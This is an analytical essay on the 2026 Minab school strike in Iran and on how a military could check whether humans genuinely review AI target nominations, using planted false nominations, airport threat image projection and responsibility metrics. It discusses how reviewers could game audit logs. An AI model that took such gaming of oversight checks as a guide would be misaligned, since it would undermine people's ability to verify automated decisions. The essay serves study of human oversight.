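On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian casualties, identified at least 157 people who were killed, 123 of them children. The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of the base.

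The New York Times (2026) described the preliminary findings of a military investigation, citing unnamed people briefed on them. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had produced the strike coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as a military target. Satellite images showed that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The building's watchtowers had gone, and it had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink.

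Other press reports describe further chances to catch the mistake. The Decoder summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July) relies mainly on three unnamed sources.

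| Available check | Was it made? | Could it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the target database after an analyst noticed changes in 2019 | No; the analyst's note was in a tool with no link to the database (The Decoder) | Yes, years before the strike |
| Use newer imagery or data to update an old target file | Expected, but apparently not done (The New York Times) | Probably |
| Act on warnings that the intelligence was out of date | No; senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" (Cohen) | Only if it led to another check |
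| Look over the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Normal practice, but not confirmed for this target (Albergotti) | Unlikely without older images for comparison |
| Vet the underlying intelligence | Unclear (The Decoder) | Probably, if it included other sources |

None of these entries is an official finding. The newspapers' unnamed sources may also overlap, so several similar reports are not necessarily independent confirmation.

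According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the bypassed warnings to re-verify the intelligence were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If so, the software was prompting people to check and commanders overrode it, which differs from the usual case of a person trusting a machine too much. The warnings may have been easy to dismiss if they also appeared on many valid targets. The Decoder mentions that some US target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, so old files were not unusual.

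Looking at the imagery would not necessarily have helped, because a picture shows a building's walls and paint but not what people use it for. Albergotti explains that reviewers who had outdated information and no older pictures for comparison had little reason to doubt that the site was military. But an independent source was easy to find, since even Iranian business listings included the school.

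The age of the imagery may not be the whole explanation either. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the pictures were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence was up by then, and an analyst noticed that year that the site had changed. The old pictures may therefore have already contained clues that later reviewers missed, although the dates are approximate and the playground or the coloured walls could have come later. The timing suggests that newer pictures alone might not have been enough unless someone also asked whether the label was still right.

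The clearest official finding about verification comes from a UN fact-finding mission on Iran. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission concluded that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site it attacked, without adequately verifying this or confirming that the building was a military objective. The mission judged this reckless, which is more serious than negligent, and found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

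This account differs somewhat from the press reports of an old database label. A recent image might have shown a playground, but not whether a commander was inside the building. Both errors could have occurred, and they would have required different checks.

The mission also had to work from outside the US military. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). In a passage quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission cites civil-society organisations that considered verification failures, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Proof that commanders had knowingly bypassed warnings about this target would considerably strengthen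 the finding of recklessness by showing that they knew of the risk.

### Did a machine nominate the school?

Press accounts disagree about how much AI contributed. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab base was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years.

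In October, however, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described the strike as AI-assisted but AI's role in it as unresolved. Unnamed sources may also have an interest in which explanation is accepted. For example, people responsible for the software might prefer to blame the database, and vice versa.

Even if the original mistake was an old label, using Maven could have affected the review. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old label, and reviewers may question that label less when it appears in a polished display among hundreds of correct ones. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened at Minab because the military hasn't published its inquiry.

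The Pentagon has not clarified the matter. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. He may well be right, but a person can make the final decision without checking the machine's recommendation.

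Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures don't resolve the question, because they measure how well the system recognises objects in images, not the share of its nominations that are correct (its PPV). They also don't cover failures like the one reported at Minab, where a known building had an old label. For nominations that do come from imagery, the figures suggest that a careful analyst could correct many of the software's mistakes but would still misidentify about one object in six.

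People have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times reports that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site and ordered the strike, which killed three people. The planners accepted the CIA's nomination much as an operator might accept a machine's.

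Staff shortages may also have made checks less likely at Minab. Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that suitable people were already hard to find in 2017. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth had drastically cut a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Neither account shows that more staff would have saved the school.

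### The September hearing and the unpublished inquiry

Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in Washington on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is consistent with the laboratory findings that people can approve wrong advice even after opening the evidence against it. However, the testimony concerns a general danger and does not establish what reviewers did in Iran.

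Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that if AI produces targets at machine speed, Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight, so they should redesign it and agree now which judgements must remain human. The warning about volume is persuasive, but Cohen's sources blame what happened at Minab on a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and commanders can rush with or without AI.

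The Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school attack was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. Cohen reports that an investigating officer from outside Central Command had submitted a report to the command in April. As of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a press report that Hegseth's advisers had delayed publication until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

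The delay may have left people approving new targets from the same database unaware of which check had failed. Cohen's sources say that Central Command restricted what investigators had learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. By early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

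## How could a military tell a real review from a rubber stamp?

A military can examine review records that outsiders never see. The share of nominations approved is the easiest figure to get from these records, but it is very weak evidence of whether anyone checked the nominations.

### Two reviewers with the same record

Suppose 95% of an aid's nominations are correct (a PPV of 95%). In the long run, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of them and a reviewer who stamps everything approves 100%. But in a batch of 40, there is a 13% chance (0.95 to the power of 40) that no nomination is false. In that case both reviewers approve all 40, so their approval records are identical.

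*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI to build and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is true only over a long enough run of nominations. With a positive predictive value (PPV) of 95%, the chance that none is false drops below 1% after 90 nominations, and with a PPV of 99%, after 459.

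A larger batch reduces the role of luck, but the force still has to know the PPV. Suppose reviewers approve 97% of several thousand nominations. They may have caught every error if the PPV is 97%, but at most three in five if it is 95%. To estimate the PPV, someone has to check a random sample thoroughly, and even a sample of 400 in which 95% were right is compatible with a PPV anywhere from about 92% to 97%.

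Setting a target for rejections would make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting nominations at random. In its audit guidance *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, asks organisations to log each override and the reason for it. An auditor can check a reason such as "the later picture shows a bus" against the picture. But if only rejections need a reason, approval becomes easier than rejection. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes a similar imbalance in hiring, where a manager may consider a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but reject another with a click because of a low automated score.

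### What the records could show

A force could use click logs or eye tracking to record which sources a reviewer opened before each decision and for how long. Like a short review time, this record can prove that a reviewer skipped a particular check, but not that a check was done well. Reviewers who know that auditors count opened files may also open every file without reading it.

Average review times hide the most useful information, which is how the time varies with the evidence. One reviewer might spend 60 seconds on each of 100 nominations. Another might spend 30 seconds on each of the 90 whose sources agree, and five and a half minutes on each of the ten whose sources conflict. Both average 60 seconds, but only the second reviewer's times suggest that the reviewer was responding to the evidence.

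The AutoCAMS students who caught a wrong diagnosis slowed down, and a similar slowdown suggests that a reviewer has reacted to a contradiction. A reviewer who doesn't slow down is harder to judge, because an experienced analyst may recognise a bus at a glance. An auditor also needs to know which nominations had conflicting evidence, and this may only become clear afterwards.

A military would need to measure how many errors its operators catch, because their speed and confidence can improve without their accuracy improving. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of presenting an AI agent's work to the people checking it. With the paper's new interface, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

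### Planting false nominations

The most direct test is to mix known false nominations with the real ones and count how many of the false ones the reviewer rejects. The ICO suggests a similar test for civilian systems, which it calls "mystery shopping".

If a reviewer catches a share q of false nominations, the chance of missing all ten planted ones is (1 − q)¹⁰. When q is 26%, that chance is about 5%. A reviewer who misses all ten therefore has a catch rate below 26%, with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, one who catches all ten has a catch rate above 74%. Results in between are much less informative. A reviewer who catches eight of ten could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%.

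Ten planted cases are therefore enough to identify someone who approves nearly everything, but not to rank competent reviewers. A unit can measure its overall catch rate more precisely by pooling results. If 50 reviewers each see ten planted cases, the combined rate is accurate to within about four percentage points.

Reviewers may have a low catch rate because the errors are hard to detect from the evidence they are given. Effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, as well as on the overseer's ability to identify them and the means of intervening (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). A force could check this by giving the same cases to good analysts with plenty of time and no advice from the aid. If they also miss the errors, reviewers need better evidence more than retraining. The test should also include nominations known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything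 will catch every planted error.

Planting cases also changes the behaviour it measures. Adding 20 false nominations to 1,000 with a PPV of 95% lowers the PPV that reviewers experience to about 93%, which may lead them to check more. This is a benefit if the planting continues, but a one-month test could overstate how careful reviewers are afterwards.

### What airports have learned

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fake. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding them, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

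Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. On average, it took 125 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores came from real differences between screeners. It took 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person. If 2.9% of nominations were planted, the same rate as at this airport, a target reviewer who handled 20 nominations a day would need about 370 working days to see 214 planted cases.

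The planted images also became less informative over time. As average scores rose, more screeners approached the maximum, and by the last six months it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. The screeners may have become better at their work or learned to recognise the fakes. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so screeners had many chances to see the same ones again.

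Still, the scores reflected how well screeners found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to get prohibited items through in their baggage, and screeners caught the items 79% of the time. When a screener's score on planted images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher. But screeners did better on planted images than in covert tests, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

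Fake threats that look artificial seem to lower the miss rate only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine images from an airport's system. About one planted image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. They estimate that without the misaligned items, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

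A convincing false target nomination would be harder to make than a fake bomb in a single X-ray image. A nomination may come with several pictures, coordinates, times and intelligence reports, and a mismatch between any of them could reveal that it is false. Adapting real mistakes from past operations might work better than inventing new ones.

The screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied also had no automated explosives detection, so their scores show how well they searched, not whether they checked a machine's recommendations. Maguire and Dunn evaluated planted images for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a scanner that detects explosives automatically. Screening with that scanner is closer to reviewing target nominations.

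Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. Similarly, a target reviewer who rejects a nomination and immediately learns that it wasn't a test might conclude that the target is genuine. Delaying the feedback until the real case is closed would avoid this.

### When a test looks real

In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport correctly flagged what looked like an explosive on an X-ray monitor, but the image had been planted as a test. Schneier (2006) explains in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* that the software should have displayed the words "This is a test" after a short delay, but failed to do so. Staff searched the bags on the conveyor belt and couldn't find the device. According to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*, officials closed the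 checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights.

A more alarming military example occurred on 9 November 1979, when simulated data entered the live computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, and appeared to show a mass raid. The data were not meant to test whether anyone was checking. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that the Soviet leadership later complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false warnings. As a remedy, NORAD built a site for developing and testing software away from the operational system, as GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes.

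A military can test reviewers by planting false targets among the nominations, but if a careless reviewer approves one and the software fails to intercept it, the coordinates go to a strike team. Running the test on a separate system would prevent this, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

A force could avoid planting anything by having other analysts re-examine a random sample of approved nominations. If 95% of nominations are correct before review and reviewers stamp everything, about ten of every 200 approved nominations will be false. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors and reject nothing that is correct, about two will be false. Re-examination is much safer than planting, provided it happens before any strike, but it will miss errors if the second group relies on the same outdated database as the first.

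### How much can a diligent reviewer contribute?

A reviewer can check every nomination conscientiously and still have little influence on what happens. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, of Tel Aviv University, developed a way to quantify this influence, which they call causal responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply it to a weapon system that classifies objects and leaves a person to decide whether to attack. The human share is

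H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the aid's classification, Z is the outcome (attack or no attack), and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is how uncertain the outcome is before anyone knows the aid's classification, and H(Z | Y) is how uncertain it remains afterwards. If the person always follows the aid, knowing the classification removes all the uncertainty, and the human share is 0. If the person's decisions are unrelated to the aid's classifications, the share is 1.

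They then calculated the share for an ideally rational person who knows how accurate the aid is. The result depends mainly on how well the person and the aid can each tell targets from other objects, measured by d′. The human share falls below 20% when the aid's d′ is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as high. The result is the same whether the person must authorise each attack or only has the power to stop it, but the calculation ignores time pressure.

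These figures assume that the person and the aid observe different, uncorrelated features of the object. A reviewer who looks at the same picture the software analyzed would probably add even less.

A review can be useful even when the human share is small. Suppose an aid nominates 100 of 1,000 objects, 95 of them correctly, and a perfect reviewer rejects the five mistakes. The reviewer has prevented five wrongful attacks, but the human share is only about 6%, because the aid's classification still predicts nearly every outcome. A reviewer who approved the five mistakes and rejected five genuine targets at random would produce the same share.

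A laboratory experiment shows that a larger share can even accompany worse decisions. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave 60 students a simulated quality-control task. The students used the length of a rectangle and a red or green signal to judge whether a product was defective.

| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best human share | Actual human share | d′ of student and aid together |
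|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

Students who were poor at the task but had a good aid contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They reached a d′ of 2.0 with the aid, while the aid alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better by following it. The measure is therefore more useful for deciding whether a planned human role could make a difference than for judging whether a particular reviewer is careful.

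*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for investigating a single decision after something has gone wrong. The first compares the person's final assessment with the assessments implied by the aid's information alone and by the person's own information alone. The second rates how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew at the time. A reviewer who approved a nomination without opening the imagery would score zero on the first measure but could get the maximum score on the second, because approval may well be the best choice for someone who knows only that the aid is usually right. An inquiry would therefore also have to ask what the reviewer could have looked at.

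### Context and legal judgement

One could reply to Douer and Meyer that reviewers do more than recognise objects. They may know that a unit has left the area, or that families are sheltering in the building next door. They also have to judge whether an attack would be lawful, which takes more than correctly identifying a launcher.

The model partly supports this reply. If the person weighs the possible outcomes very differently from the aid's designers, the human share rises to 40–50% even when the aid's d′ is three times as high. Douer and Meyer also say that people can contribute substantially when they have independent sources or are better at choosing what to do. But they expected future weapons to outperform people at telling combatants from civilians and assessing the risk of civilian harm. If they are right, the case for human review would rest more on legal and moral judgement than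 on accuracy.

Reviewers who can supply context may not do so. Under UK regulators' guidance, as summarised in Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, reviewers should consider all the available input data and additional factors. A reviewer who sees only a picture and a label can't do this. A force could test whether reviewers consider context by planting cases in which the software has identified the object correctly but other evidence shows that it should not be attacked, such as a military lorry now delivering food to a shelter.

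Reviewers also need to know what the aid has left out. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, give the example of COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk for American courts. It used more than 130 inputs, but the severity of the crime was not one of them. Judges were not told this, so they probably left severity out of their own risk assessments too. An analyst could make the same mistake by assuming the software had already taken a nearby school into account.

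### Verification as a legal test

Hondrich and Ruschemeier discuss civilian decisions, such as those about benefits and credit. European data-protection law largely prohibits fully automated decisions in these areas but regulates decision support far less strictly. Adding a person who clicks "approve" can therefore move a system into the less regulated category, however little that person does.

They argue that the law should look at verification, which they consider the key variable in reducing automation bias. Human involvement counts as meaningful only if the output can be verified in practice. This depends on how many steps it takes to check the system, whether the user is inclined and able to check, and whether the circumstances allow it. They think the weakest of these factors limits verification, so even a motivated expert with plenty of time can't verify a nomination if the system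 doesn't show the evidence behind it.

This is persuasive for extreme cases, but the studies they cite show only that changing one factor can change automation bias. That would also be true if strength in one area could partly compensate for weakness in another. The AutoCAMS students who opened every reading and still followed the wrong advice would have passed a legal test that counted only completed checks, so such a test would also need to include evidence that reviewers catch errors.

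The argument also applies to the duty in *Additional Protocol I* to do everything feasible to verify a target, although data-protection law does not govern attacks. If a force chooses a system whose recommendations nobody can check in the time available, it has itself made verification less feasible.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. Of these, authority is the easiest to overlook in a log of reviewers' clicks. The ICO likewise expects reviewers to have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. A military could examine reviewers' authority by following up each objection to see whether anyone delayed or cancelled the strike, and what happened to the reviewer who raised it.
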